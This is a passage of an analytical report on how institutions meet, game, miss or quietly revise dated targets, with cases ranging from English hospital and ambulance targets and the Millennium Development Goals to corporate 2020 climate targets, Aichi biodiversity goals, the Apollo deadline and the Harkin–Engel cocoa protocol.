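A comparison among English hospitals partly answers that worry. Propper and colleagues measured the pressure on each hospital as the percentage of its waiting list that would break the limit by the end of the quarter unless the hospital treated them. In an average hospital, one extra percentage point of pressure led to about 40 more admissions in a quarter. It also led to 8 more patients being suspended from the list, which stopped the count of their waiting time, and 14 more being removed altogether. Death rates did not rise with pressure. Hospitals had legitimate reasons for suspensions and removals, since patients fall ill, move or go elsewhere. Propper and colleagues concluded that the removals reflected better management of the lists or were too few to affect results overall, but they had no data on what happened to the patients who left the lists.

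Hospitals also put off the work needed to meet the limit. The limit tightened every spring, and the share of patients about to exceed it jumped, then fell over the following months. Managers had known the dates for years, but most did not treat enough people in advance to smooth out the jump.

### Gaming

Propper and colleagues studied the wait between a specialist's decision to admit a patient and the admission, which leaves out any earlier waiting. *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (Healthcare Economist, 2014) quotes a study by Marques and colleagues of joint replacements between 2006 and 2009. They found that official waits fell sharply while the total time patients spent waiting in hospital care did not. Patients with short official waits had spent longer in a "work-up" period before they joined the list. The study covers later years and has no Scottish comparison, so it does not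 overturn the earlier result, but it suggests that hospitals could meet some of the later, tighter limits by delaying when patients joined the list.

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, gathered evidence of such gaming from audits, inspections and surveys. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Death rates would not capture these cases, so Propper's finding that quality held up is compatible with serious harm of this kind.

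Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours. In 2004–05, official figures showed that 96 per cent of patients were dealt with in time, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey said they had been. Some of the gap may be due to patients misjudging time. Doctors also reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the weeks when officials measured waiting times. Some hospitals kept patients outside in ambulances until staff were sure they could see them within four hours of entering, which tied up vehicles that other people needed.

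Ambulance records give the clearest statistical evidence of staff altering data to meet a target. Crews had to reach 75 per cent of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within eight minutes. If staff record times honestly, the number of calls at each response time declines fairly smoothly past the peak. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, describe how the health inspectorate used the number of calls logged between seven and eight minutes to predict how many should fall between eight and nine. Staff in about a third of English ambulance services had "corrected" times by hand, and in the worst cases the records showed a spike at eight minutes and very few calls just after it.

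The inspectors estimated that the largest corrections added at most 6 per cent to a service's performance, while reported performance had improved by up to 20 per cent since 1999. Most of that gain was therefore real in the sense that ambulances arrived sooner. The effects of two other weaknesses are harder to measure. Each service decided for itself which calls were life-threatening, and the share ranged from under 10 per cent of emergencies to over 50. The clock also stopped when the first vehicle arrived. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* points out that this could be a motorbike, and that one in four patients who needed hospital treatment then had a hidden wait for a vehicle that could carry them.

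The form of the limit seems to have affected how services gamed it. Emergency departments and ambulance services faced a fixed limit, and cases bunched just inside it, as expected from the earlier arithmetic about pass marks. Propper and colleagues found no such bunching on the waiting lists, where the limit fell every year. A patient left waiting just under 12 months one spring would be over the limit by the next, so keeping patients just inside it was nearly useless. Hospitals still suspended patients and removed them from the lists.

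### The Millennium Development Goals

In September 2000, leaders of 189 countries signed the UN's Millennium Declaration, from which officials drew eight Millennium Development Goals on poverty, education, health and the environment. The deadline for most was 2015, with progress measured from 1990. Governments that missed a goal faced no penalty, whereas hospital managers in England could lose their jobs over a target. Every developing country had the same goals from the same date, so researchers had no comparison group like the one Scotland provided for England's hospital targets, and most have compared the world before and after 2000.

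McArthur and Rasmussen (2017), in *Change of Pace*, extended each country's earlier trend to 2015 and compared it with what happened. In low-income countries, the annual rate of decline in child mortality sped up by more than two percentage points on average. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a country loses 100 of every 1,000 children before their fifth birthday. After 15 years, it would lose 74 if the rate fell by 2 per cent a year and 54 if it fell by 4 per cent. With a million births a year, the faster decline would mean about 20,000 fewer deaths in the final year.

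Brookings' *Taking stock (once more) of the Millennium Development Goal era* gives the totals from the 2018 journal version of the work. Faster progress saved 20.9 to 30.3 million additional lives, about two-thirds of them in sub-Saharan Africa. These included 9.7 to 18.7 million children, 7.7 million people with HIV and about 3.2 million people with tuberculosis. At least 74 million more children finished primary school than if earlier trends had continued.

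The estimate for children nearly doubles depending on which years count as "before". Progress was unusually slow in the early 1990s, so later progress looks better against the trend for the whole decade than against the trend from 1996 to 2001.

Other goals show little sign of a change of pace. Progress on drinking water slowed in many populous countries, and the 2017 paper estimated that 99 million fewer people had access in 2015 than would have if 1990s trends had continued. Hunger also fell more slowly than before in several of the largest countries. Developing countries lost over 700,000 square kilometres of forest. Extreme poverty fell faster, but only 36 countries had enough data for a proper comparison. Middle-income countries made larger total gains than poor ones, but they were already improving quickly and sped up less.

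McArthur and Rasmussen did not claim that the goals caused any of this. They argued that outcomes did change and that China and India do not explain the change, since the two countries together accounted for only about a fifth of the lives saved. The 2017 paper discloses that McArthur had managed the UN project that advised on how to achieve the goals.

Friedman (2013), in *Causal Inference and the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)*, objected that the change came too early. He estimated the year, between 1992 and 2008, when each indicator's trend bent most clearly. The goals could not have caused a bend in 2000 or earlier. About half of the indicators had no bend, and about a third, including child mortality, began improving faster before 2001. Only the debt payments of poor countries improved clearly after that date in every version of the analysis. Many of the targets had come from UN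 conferences in the 1990s, and campaigns on them were already running. A 1990 summit, for example, had set ten-year goals for children's health.

McArthur and Rasmussen reply that the year a trend changed is the wrong thing to look for. A trend might start improving in 1996 and then settle after 2005 at twice its old pace, and Friedman's test would record only the 1996 change. They also criticise his HIV measure, the share of young people infected. Treatment keeps infected people alive, so that share can stay high while deaths fall sharply.

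Friedman's evidence on timing is a serious problem for anyone who credits the goals with the whole gain in child survival, and McArthur and Rasmussen's more cautious baseline removes only part of that problem. HIV treatment shows a cleaner break with the past, but there is a good rival explanation for it. Effective drug combinations became standard care in 1997, and between 2001 and 2003 donors created large funds to pay for them in poor countries. The goals may have helped to raise that money, but the statistics cannot establish whether donors would have given it anyway.

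Averages may also hide effects in some places. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Did the Millennium Development Goals change trends in child mortality?* describes an analysis that found no overall change in trend across 129 developing countries. Devpolicy Blog's *Fortnightly links* (2018) mentions another paper that credits the goals with faster poverty reduction, mainly in states with more capacity to act. On this evidence, a goal without penalties works best for governments that could already do much of the job.

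### All pupils proficient by 2014

The No Child Left Behind Act, which became US law in January 2002, required states to bring all pupils to a "proficient" level in reading and mathematics by the 2013–14 school year. Each state wrote its own tests and chose its own pass mark. Schools had to raise the share of pupils who passed, year by year. Those that received federal money for poor pupils and kept falling short had to offer transfers and tutoring, and eventually to reorganise.

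Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach, in *Left Behind by Design* (2010), tested whether Chicago schools concentrated on pupils near the pass mark. They used the scores of fifth-graders who sat the state test in 2001, before the No Child Left Behind Act, to predict how fifth-graders in 2002 would score given their third-grade results. Pupils in the middle of the range scored higher than predicted in both reading and maths, while the weakest did not, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. The same pattern had followed a similar reform by the city in 1996.

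The study covers one city, and the 2002 pupils took the test only months after the law passed, so it cannot show the law's effect over twelve years. Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob's *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011) compares states that already judged schools by test results with states where the law introduced this. It uses a national test that carried no penalties for schools, so teachers had little reason to coach for it. By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by 0.23 standard deviations, a substantial gain that weak pupils shared. Fourth-grade reading did not improve. The comparison would be misleading if the two groups of states had also changed other school policies in different ways.

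These results conflict on the weakest pupils, perhaps because the pass marks differed, and weak pupils are more likely to reach a low one. Neal and Schanzenbach argue that the choice of standard determines which pupils get teachers' time.

States could also raise the share of pupils rated "proficient" by lowering the standard, without any improvement in learning. The National Center for Education Statistics, a federal agency, compared the states' standards by converting them to scores on the national test. For each state, it used the score reached by the same share of pupils as had passed the state's own test. In a 2009 report, it found that 15 states had lowered at least one standard between 2005 and 2007.

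No Child Left Behind's 2014 deadline encouraged states to delay. According to the Center on Education Policy, a research group in Washington, 23 states scheduled small gains in the early years and very steep ones close to 2014. By 2011 the steep years had arrived, and many schools faced being labelled as failing. That September the Obama administration offered to release states from the deadline if they adopted other reforms, and by 2014 more than 40 had waivers. Congress replaced the law in 2015, and the officials who wrote the back-loaded schedules had bet correctly that nobody would enforce the final targets.

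### China's last months

China's five-year plan for 2006 to 2010 set a target of cutting energy intensity, the energy used per unit of economic output, by about 20 per cent, and the central government enforced the deadline. It divided the target among the provinces and made it part of the performance reviews on which officials' careers depended. In early 2010 energy intensity was rising again, after the government had spent heavily on construction to fight the financial crisis, and China risked missing the target.

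In August the industry ministry ordered more than 2,000 plants to close outdated capacity by the end of September. Provinces including Hebei, Zhejiang and Jiangsu rationed electricity to factories, and in one Hebei county the cuts reached homes and traffic lights. Closing a steel mill for three months lowers a province's energy intensity because a mill uses far more energy per unit of output than the rest of the economy, but it does little for efficiency if the mill reopens in January. Many factories bought diesel generators to keep working. The generators burned fuel less efficiently than power stations and contributed to a diesel shortage that autumn.

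The Chinese government reported that energy intensity fell 19.1 per cent over the five years and declared the target basically met. Estimates of how much the target contributed depend on the baseline even more than they do for the development goals. In a 2011 assessment of the plan in *Energy Policy*, Lynn Price and colleagues note that energy intensity fell by about 5 per cent a year from 1980 to 2002, then rose by about 5 per cent a year until 2005. Intensity would have fallen 23 per cent by 2010, more than it did, if the earlier decline had resumed without the target, and risen 28 per cent if the recent increase had continued. Every province had a target, so there is no comparison group within China to show which baseline is closer. Price and colleagues did find that most of the specific programmes, such as energy-saving contracts with the thousand largest industrial firms, were on course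 to deliver their planned savings. These programmes began years before the scramble to meet the target, so they are better evidence of an effect than the final figure.

The final figure also rests on doubtful statistics. Dabo Guan and colleagues, in *The Gigatonne Gap in China's Carbon Dioxide Inventories* (2012), calculated China's 2010 emissions from both national and provincial energy data. The two totals differed by 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Provinces may count the same coal twice as it crosses their borders, so the gap does not prove that anyone cheated on the energy target. But with an uncertainty that large, the true fall could have been several points more or less than 19 per cent.

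### Who loses when a target is missed

Targets changed the measured figure most where somebody stood to lose by missing them. The ambulance case isolates this effect best, because all four UK countries adopted the same eight-minute target but only England built it into annual "star ratings". These gave each NHS organisation zero to three stars, and newspapers printed the results. In 2001 six of the twelve chief executives whose hospitals received no stars lost their jobs. Ambulance services joined the scheme in 2002. Bevan and Hamblin report that three English services met the target in 2000–01 and 26 of 31 did so in 2004–05. Wales, where the deadline was also 2001, never met it. Its government lowered the requirement to 65 per cent of calls and then to 60, and the service missed those too. Scotland and Northern Ireland also stayed below 60 per cent, but the comparison with them is less fair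 because their deadlines came later.

Hospital waiting times followed the same pattern. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared England and Wales. The two had similar policies and resources until 2001, then differed mainly in how they treated hospitals that failed. Waits in England fell relative to those in Wales. Auditors in Wales found a perception that hospitals got extra money for missing waiting targets.

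It remains unclear whether managers feared for their jobs or their reputations. Bevan and Hamblin draw on an experiment with 24 hospitals in Wisconsin, in which researchers published rankings for some, sent results privately to the managers of others and gave a third group no results. The publicly ranked hospitals did significantly more to improve. Their patients did not go elsewhere and nobody had threatened to dismiss their managers, so embarrassment was apparently enough. The English ratings combined embarrassment with the threat of dismissal, and no study has separated their effects.

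A target's effect can also end when the pressure to meet it ends. For several years, the star ratings included a minor requirement to reach less urgent ambulance calls within 14 minutes in urban areas or 19 minutes in rural areas. Performance had barely improved under this requirement, and got worse when officials dropped the requirement for six months from April 2004.

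## Counts of what happened when target years arrived

People tend to remember famous successes and embarrassing failures, which are a poor guide to how targets usually turn out. An audit avoids this problem by recording what happened to every target in a group with the same end year. It can show how often organisations meet their targets and how often nobody finds out whether they did, but it cannot estimate a target's effect the way the comparison of England with Scotland could.

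### Corporate emissions targets for 2020

Jiang, Kim and Lu, whose study was cited earlier for how rarely the media notice a missed climate target, carried out an audit of this kind. They used yearly questionnaires from CDP, a non-profit organisation that collects environmental data, in which companies list their emissions targets and state how much of each they have completed. They kept targets that ended in 2020, ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 per cent of either a firm's direct emissions or the emissions from energy it bought. That left 1,041 firms, whose direct emissions came to about 5 per cent of the world total. The firms' targets called for an average cut of 24 per cent.

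A target counted as achieved if the firm had reported completing it, even years early. It counted as failed if the firm was still reporting on it in the 2021 questionnaire but had not completed it. It counted as a *disappeared target* if the firm stopped reporting on it before 2021 without having completed it, but kept answering CDP's other questions. By these rules, 633 firms (61 per cent) achieved their targets, 88 (9 per cent) failed and 320 (31 per cent) had targets that disappeared.

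The rules slightly favor the firms. A firm that achieved one target and stopped reporting on another counted as a success. The study also left out firms that had stopped answering CDP altogether, assuming that business events such as mergers were usually the cause. The firms reported all the outcomes themselves, although the researchers did check that firms in the failed group had cut emissions less than the achievers.

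Some of the 320 firms probably saw that they would miss and quietly dropped the target, while others replaced it with a more ambitious one for a later year. The 320 firms cut their emissions about as much as the achievers, but had more often been behind schedule in earlier years. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15 per cent happened in 2020. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability*, 117 of the firms had promised to cut their total emissions, rather than emissions per unit of output. Because these firms kept disclosing their emissions, the researchers could work out that 63 per cent would have missed their targets.

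The researchers' agreement with CDP prevents them from naming these firms, but Columbia News Service found a public example in Finnair, Finland's national airline. In 2017 Finnair announced that by 2020 it would cut its emissions intensity, the carbon it emits per unit of traffic, by about 17 per cent from the 2013 level. When 2020 arrived, Finnair did not mention the target in its financial statements. In March 2020 it had set new targets, to halve its net emissions between 2019 and the end of 2025 and to become carbon neutral by 2045, under what it called the industry's most ambitious sustainability strategy.

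Finnair replaced both of those targets in October 2024, 14 months before the first fell due. Its new target is a 34.5 per cent cut in emissions intensity between 2023 and 2033, according to Biobased Diesel's *Finnair redefines its climate commitments, pushes back net-zero target date*, and its net-zero date moved to 2050. Finnair cited its finances after the pandemic, the closure of Russian airspace and its decision to stop relying on offsets, which are payments for emission cuts made elsewhere. The old goal depended largely on offsets and the new one excludes them, so the two are hard to compare. Finnair estimates that the new target would cut its total emissions by only about 13 per cent. Compared with the 34.5 per cent cut in intensity, this implies that the airline expects its traffic to grow by about a third.

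### Two success rates from one set of firms

The success rate of companies' 2020 climate targets depends on whether the count includes firms that reported no outcome. Of the 721 firms that reported one, 633 met their targets, or 88 per cent. Measured against all 1,041 firms, the rate falls to 61 per cent. About two in five firms did not demonstrate success, and most of those reported no outcome. An investor who saw only the 88 per cent figure would conclude that companies nearly always keep their climate promises and that the few failures are public.

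The true rate probably lies in between. If the 63 per cent miss rate applied to all 320 disappeared firms, about 118 would have met their targets and 202 would have missed them, for an overall success rate of 72 per cent. Firms would then have left more than two misses unreported for every one they reported to CDP. The assumption is untested, because outsiders cannot work out the result of most targets based on emissions per unit of output.

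The choice also changes which industries look good. This table uses the study's counts by industry.

| Industry | Achieved | Failed | Disappeared | Success among firms that reported | Success among all firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 42 | 3 | 14 | 93% | 71% |
| Utilities | 31 | 2 | 18 | 94% | 61% |
| Energy | 15 | 2 | 11 | 88% | 54% |
| Materials | 62 | 17 | 42 | 78% | 51% |
| All 11 industries | 633 | 88 | 320 | 88% | 61% |

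Energy companies match the average if the auditor ignores disappeared targets, but rank second from bottom if the auditor includes them. Under the first method, a firm that expects to miss its target can improve its industry's score if it stops reporting. Anyone who counts AI companies' safety pledges also has to decide whether to include companies that stop reporting.

The study found more disappeared targets in countries that required firms to publish environmental information, where 34 per cent of firms had them, compared with 22 per cent elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms under more pressure may lose less by dropping a target than by missing it, or that firms elsewhere may report success less reliably. A firm can also obey a general duty to publish environmental data without reporting how an old target ended. The earlier calculation, in which compulsory reporting worked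 like an enormous fine, assumed a rule that required firms to report outcomes.

### Penalties for missing and rewards for announcing

Firms publicised their successes and mostly kept quiet about failures. Twelve firms issued press releases about the outcome of their targets, and all twelve had succeeded. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 failed firms. Only 26 of these reports acknowledged the miss, 16 of them in plain words such as "missed". In the other ten, readers could see the miss only by comparing the target with the result. The media covered 48 successes and three failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear. All three companies had admitted the failure in their own reports. The researchers found no articles about targets that had disappeared.

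Jiang and colleagues then looked for penalties. They measured each firm's *abnormal return*, the part of a share's rise or fall that the wider market does not explain, over three days around CDP's release of the data to investors in October 2021, around the firms' sustainability reports and around media coverage. Share prices did not react significantly to any of these. The researchers also compared changes at failed and successful firms in the tone of environmental news, scores from two rating agencies and the number of environmental proposals from shareholders, and again found no significant penalty.

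They tested several innocent explanations for the result. Investors might have reacted earlier, when firms first fell behind, or forgiven firms that had set ambitious targets or suffered in the pandemic. Emissions might also matter little in some industries. None of these explained the result, although one rating agency, MSCI, lowered the environmental scores of firms that had missed unambitious targets.

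The evidence that failure goes unpunished is weaker than the evidence that it goes unnoticed. Only 88 firms failed, so the analysis could have missed moderate penalties. The test of shareholder proposals covered only American firms, and only 16 of the failed firms were American. The data also end in 2021, only months after investors could see the outcomes. After press coverage of their failures, FedEx and Kraft Heinz shares fell by about 4 and 6 per cent more than the market would predict, measured from the day before the article to ten days after it. Both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two companies are weak evidence, since other news could have moved their shares. But if the press coverage did cause the falls, the penalty fell on firms that had been candid and not on those that had said nothing.

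Announcing a target brought clearer benefits. The media covered the announcements of 89 firms and the outcomes of 51. Share prices did not respond to announcements either. In a December 2023 draft of the study, the gains in reputation were 1.3 per cent for long-term media sentiment and between 2.1 and 3.9 per cent for the agencies' environmental scores. These gains are small, but firms receive them years before anyone can check whether the target was met.

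The researchers also found that firms that set targets later tended to have worse environmental records. They took this as a sign that these firms had seen how minor the consequences of missing a target were and were making promises they might not intend to keep. It could equally mean that the greenest firms set targets first and more ordinary ones followed.

An industry can make it harder for targets to disappear by agreeing on common definitions and yearly reports. The Ellen MacArthur Foundation, a charity that promotes reuse and recycling, and the UN Environment Programme did this in 2018 with companies that accounted for about a fifth of the world's plastic packaging. In its 2023 review, the foundation found that brands and retailers had more than doubled the share of recycled plastic in their packaging since 2018, to about 12 per cent, against a combined 2025 target of 26 per cent. The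 companies had also promised to make all their plastic packaging reusable, recyclable or compostable by 2025, and the foundation expected most of them to miss that target. The review was a progress check two years before the deadline, but the common measures allowed outsiders to see the shortfall coming.

### Biodiversity targets for 2020

In 2010, at a meeting in Japan's Aichi prefecture, governments set 20 biodiversity targets for 2020 under the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main global treaty on protecting species and ecosystems. The treaty secretariat's final review, summarised in its press release *Nature* (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2020), found that the world had fully met none of the targets and partially met six.

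That result depends partly on how the secretariat scored the targets. Most contained several separate demands, and the secretariat split the 20 targets into 60 elements. Appiott (2021), in *Developing the Post-2020 Global Biodiversity Framework*, reproduces the scoring rule, which counted a target as achieved only if the world met every element, and as partially achieved if it met at least one. The world met seven elements and made progress on 38. On 13 there was no progress or things got worse, and the secretariat could not determine the status of the other two. The success rate was therefore zero by target and 12 per cent by element, while 75 per cent of elements were met or showed progress.

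Bundling several demands into one target makes full success unlikely even when the work goes fairly well. Suppose each target had three elements, and the world had a 50% chance of meeting each element, independent of the others. It would meet all three only one time in eight, so it could expect to achieve two or three targets out of 20. Under Target 11, for example, countries protected the promised share of land and sea but fell short on the requirement that the protected areas be well managed and well placed.

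The Aichi result was still poor. Governments had promised to at least halve the rate of natural habitat loss, but deforestation slowed by only about a third. They had also promised to end overfishing, but the share of overfished marine stocks rose.

Countries rated their own progress more favourably, reporting on average that 34 per cent of their national targets were on track and that they would exceed another 3 per cent, according to Down To Earth (2020), an Indian environmental magazine. A government can be on track for its own target while the world misses the global one if the national target is less ambitious. The same gap has opened under the 23 targets for 2030 that governments agreed in 2022 to replace the Aichi ones. *World falling short on 22 of 23 nature targets for 2030* (Dunne, Dwyer and Chandrasekhar, 2026) quotes a draft UN review that found national plans less ambitious than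 the global targets. The final review found in October 2026 that the world was off track, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

Two of the new targets had milestones in 2025, and it is not firmly established whether either was met. One called for countries to identify their environmentally harmful subsidies by then. The draft review found too little information in national reports to decide whether countries had done so, though the evidence suggested they had not. In Dunne and colleagues' own count, only 16 per cent of 134 national reports appeared to meet the requirement.

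The other milestone was $20 billion a year in international funding for biodiversity. Reporting countries gave an average of $4.4 billion a year between 2020 and 2023, but a final judgment must wait for data on 2024 and 2025. An earlier draft described such aid as "well below the agreed 2025 milestone", but the summary of the next draft dropped that wording. Between the two drafts, comments came from campaign groups, businesses and the governments whose performance was being judged. A public target can lose attention without anyone withdrawing it if the figures arrive years late and the parties being judged have a say in the wording.

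### Sustainable Development Goals before 2030

The United Nations' *Progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals* (2026) is the latest official count for the goals. Of the 139 targets with trend data, 15 per cent are on track and 21 per cent are making moderate progress, which together make up the 36 per cent mentioned earlier. Another 32 per cent show marginal progress, 17 per cent show none, and 15 per cent have fallen back below their 2015 level.

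News reports can easily confuse these categories. India's public radio news service headlined its story *Only 36% of global SDG targets on track, says UN report* (2026), but the UN had put 15 per cent in the on-track category. That is close to an independent projection that the world will achieve 16 per cent of the targets, although the two figures come from different methods. The UN's count leaves out 30 of the 169 targets for lack of trend data, so the on-track group is about 21 targets, or 12 per cent of the full list.

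This is a projection, unlike the 2020 audits, because the goals have four years to run. Some gaps are too wide to close in that time at anything like the present pace. Maternal mortality, for example, fell by roughly 1.8 per cent a year between 2015 and 2023. It would have to fall by 14.8 per cent a year to meet the 2030 target.

### Easy successes and useful failures

By 2024, 134 countries had met the development goal for the survival of children under five, though the world as a whole still has not. The count is weak evidence of the goal's influence, because rich countries had passed that mark long before the UN set it. A country that started below the mortality limit counts the same as one that halved its child deaths to get there.

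Corporate targets raise the same problem, and it is harder to see from outside. Jiang and colleagues found that more ambitious targets were no more likely to fail. Firms may try harder when they aim higher, but some of the larger targets may also have been easier to meet. A 40 per cent cut may be easy for a company about to close its coal plants, while a 10 per cent cut may be hard for a cement maker. Chance matters too. Lockdowns reduced many firms' output in 2020, which would have helped them meet a target for total emissions.

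The study compared successful firms with unsuccessful ones, but not with similar firms that had no target, so it cannot show whether the targets reduced emissions. Such a comparison would also need to adjust for existing differences, because firms that set targets were more valuable and had better environmental records than other firms that responded to CDP.

A missed target may have done some good. The world missed the Millennium Development Goal on child mortality, but deaths fell faster after 2000 than before. One of the Aichi targets was to prevent the extinction of known threatened species, and the final review scored it as not achieved. Yet conservation work since 2010 had saved between 11 and 25 species of birds and mammals from extinction, according to an estimate that the Convention on Biological Diversity cites. The estimate covers all conservation work, including some that would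 have gone ahead without any target.

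## Case histories of moved deadlines and changed measures

Counts of expired targets show how often organisations succeed, but not who changes a target before its date or what reason they give. This section covers six cases. The United States landed people on the Moon on time, and American carmakers cut exhaust pollution years late. European governments twice renewed a research target they had missed. Chocolate companies swapped a promise for a smaller one, British ministers replaced the measure of fuel poverty, and Scotland repealed a climate target six years before it was due.

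### The Moon before 1970

On 25 May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home safely "before this decade is out". NASA had told Kennedy, based on its studies, that a landing was feasible by 1967, given approval and enough money, as Logsdon explains in *Planning for a Lunar Journey*. But according to *The NASA Position*, the agency's leaders grew wary of such a strict deadline as the plan took shape. James Webb, NASA's administrator, proposed the end of the decade instead, which left about two more years to solve unexpected problems, and the White House agreed.

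Kennedy had not yet announced a date, so this was a commitment more conservative than the estimate behind it, of the kind McConnell describes, rather than a revision. NASA needed the extra time. According to a NASA history, the agency's 1962 plans put the earliest possible landing attempt in the second half of 1967. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts, and no American crew flew again until October 1968. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969, five months before the decade ended but a year and a half after a 1967 deadline would have passed.

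Kennedy's promise also came with money. NASA says its budget rose 89 per cent right after the speech and another 101 per cent the following year, a 3.8-fold increase in two years. Long-dated promises often pass to a successor who has no stake in them, but Lyndon Johnson, who became president when Kennedy was killed in 1963, had himself passed the lunar plan to Kennedy as vice-president. By the time Johnson took office, NASA had also signed the main contracts.

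### Ninety per cent cleaner cars

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from 1975-model cars by at least 90 per cent from their 1970 levels, with a similar cut in nitrogen oxides due a year later. The Congressional Record gives the hydrocarbon limit as 0.41 grams per mile. According to MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history by the trade association for makers of emission controls, lawmakers knew that nobody could mass-produce a car that clean. They hoped the deadline would push the industry to develop the technology, an approach known as *technology-forcing*.

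By the late 1950s the engineer Eugene Houdry had built a rudimentary catalytic converter, a device that turns exhaust gases into less harmful ones. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* reports that carmakers did not adopt it, and that the government accused them of conspiring for years to keep emission controls off the market. The Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970* quotes a General Motors vice-president, Earnest Starkman, telling Congress in 1972 that fitting converters to every 1975 model might conceivably stop all production.

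The Act let the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), William Ruckelshaus, suspend the standards for one year. The EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973) records that five manufacturers applied and that he refused them until a federal court sent the case back. In April 1973 he granted the suspension but set interim standards, Time reported. A study for the California Air Resources Board found that almost all carmakers installed catalysts when the new standards took effect in 1975. Congress postponed the full standards in 1974 and again in 1977, after carmakers asked for more time and the oil crisis made fuel economy urgent. The hydrocarbon limit finally took effect in 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981, five and six years late. Congress also loosened the limit on nitrogen oxides.

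Judged only by its date, the target failed. Yet within three years of Starkman's warning, carmakers were fitting the device he had warned about, and the California study found only a minor effect on total car sales. It is less clear how much of the final result the law produced. At a White House meeting in 1969, carmakers had already agreed to cut emissions significantly by 1980, roughly when the 90 per cent standards took effect. The best evidence for the deadline's influence is therefore the 1975 converter, which carmakers introduced five years before the date they had agreed to, after not using Houdry's invention for more than a decade.

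### Three per cent of GDP for research

In March 2000 the leaders of the European Union set out to make it the world's most competitive knowledge-based economy by 2010. Two years later, at a summit in Barcelona, they agreed that spending on research and development should be "approaching 3 %" of GDP by the same year (European Commission, *More Research for Europe*, 2002). Governments were to provide a third of the money and businesses the rest. *Towards 3%* (2004), a report by EASAC, a network of European science academies, calculated that total spending would have to grow by 8 per cent a year after inflation, doubling in nine years.

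EU research spending was just under 2 per cent of GDP in 2010, according to Research Professional News. EU leaders kept the 3 per cent target in their strategy for 2020, when spending reached 2.3 per cent. The target date is now 2030. When leaders recommitted to the target, the Commission's president pointed to higher investment by Europe's main competitors, which had also been the reason for adopting it. The Commission's own economists concluded that the EU would reach 3 per cent only after 2030 unless it invested far more, Research Professional News reported.

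Even the 2020 figure made the record look better than it was. The European Commission (2024) acknowledges that the shortfall in euros shrank that year because the pandemic had reduced GDP, and with it the amount needed to reach 3 per cent. By 2022 the EU was €123 billion short, more than the budget of a seven-year EU research programme.

Businesses were supposed to supply two-thirds of the money for the EU's target of spending 3 per cent of GDP on research, but they had promised nothing, and no EU body could make them spend it. Governments also fell short on the third they controlled, which would have been 1 per cent of GDP. Their research budgets came to about 0.71 per cent in 2024, according to Mace Magazine's *EU Boosts Research Spending but Misses Long Standing Three Per Cent Target*. Some countries did better. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Gross domestic expenditure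 on R&D 2006 and 2016* (2018) lists Sweden and Austria above 3 per cent in 2016. Germany said it had reached 3 per cent in 2017 and was aiming for 3.5 per cent by 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Several Member States recall importance of investing 3% of national GDP*.

EU leaders have always kept the target for research and development spending at 3 per cent of GDP and have never changed how statisticians count it, so anyone can see that the EU missed it in 2010 and 2020, and by how much.

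### Child labour on cocoa farms

In September 2001 the chocolate industry signed the Harkin–Engel Protocol, a voluntary agreement that spared it the threat of American legislation. Senator Tom Harkin and Representative Eliot Engel had negotiated it to end the worst forms of child labour, including slavery and hazardous work, on West African cocoa farms. Its main dated promise was only that by 1 July 2005 the industry would have a public certification system to report labour practices on the farms.

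On the day of the deadline, Harkin, Engel and the cocoa industry announced that the deadline would "not be fully met" (*Joint Statement from U.S. Senator Tom Harkin, Representative Eliot Engel*, 2005). The new goal was a system covering half of the cocoa-growing areas of Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana by July 2008. Critics said the companies had built only a pilot scheme. The industry replied that it had made significant progress on a "work in progress", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Child Labor in West African Cocoa Production*.

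Two weeks before the 2008 deadline, a second *Joint Statement from U.S. Senator Tom Harkin, Representative Eliot Engel* (Harkin and Engel, 2008) reported that governments had collected data in areas growing half the cocoa. Independent checks on the data would take until the end of the year. Certification now meant surveying how common child labour was, which the statement distinguished from product certification, in which outside auditors vouch for how particular goods were made. A country could therefore complete its certification without any fall in child labour. The industry promised a verified system across both countries by the end of 2010, and one of its representatives said the commitment was not one that "expires with any one date".

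In September 2010 the participants set another target in the *Framework of Action to Support Implementation of the Harkin-Engel Protocol*, a 70 per cent reduction in the worst forms of child labour in the two countries by 2020. This was less ambitious than the protocol's original aim of elimination but easier to judge, because repeated national surveys would measure child labour against a 2008–09 baseline. Companies, governments and donors shared responsibility. Under the *Declaration of Joint Action to Support Implementation of the Harkin-Engel Protocol* (2010), the US Department of Labor committed $10 million and the industry $7 million over five years. That is about $11 for each of the 1.56 million child workers researchers later counted, although companies also paid for their own programmes.

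The research institute NORC found that the share of children in farming households in the cocoa areas who worked in cocoa rose from 31 per cent in 2008–09 to 45 per cent in 2018–19 (Walt 2020, *Big Chocolate’s child-labor problem is still far from fixed*), while cocoa production grew by 62 per cent. About 95 per cent of the working children faced at least one serious hazard, such as machetes or pesticides. The larger harvest probably drew in more children, and the farms are tiny, poor and scattered, so companies could not have solved the problem alone. But NORC estimated that the industry's programmes reached only a fifth of farmers.

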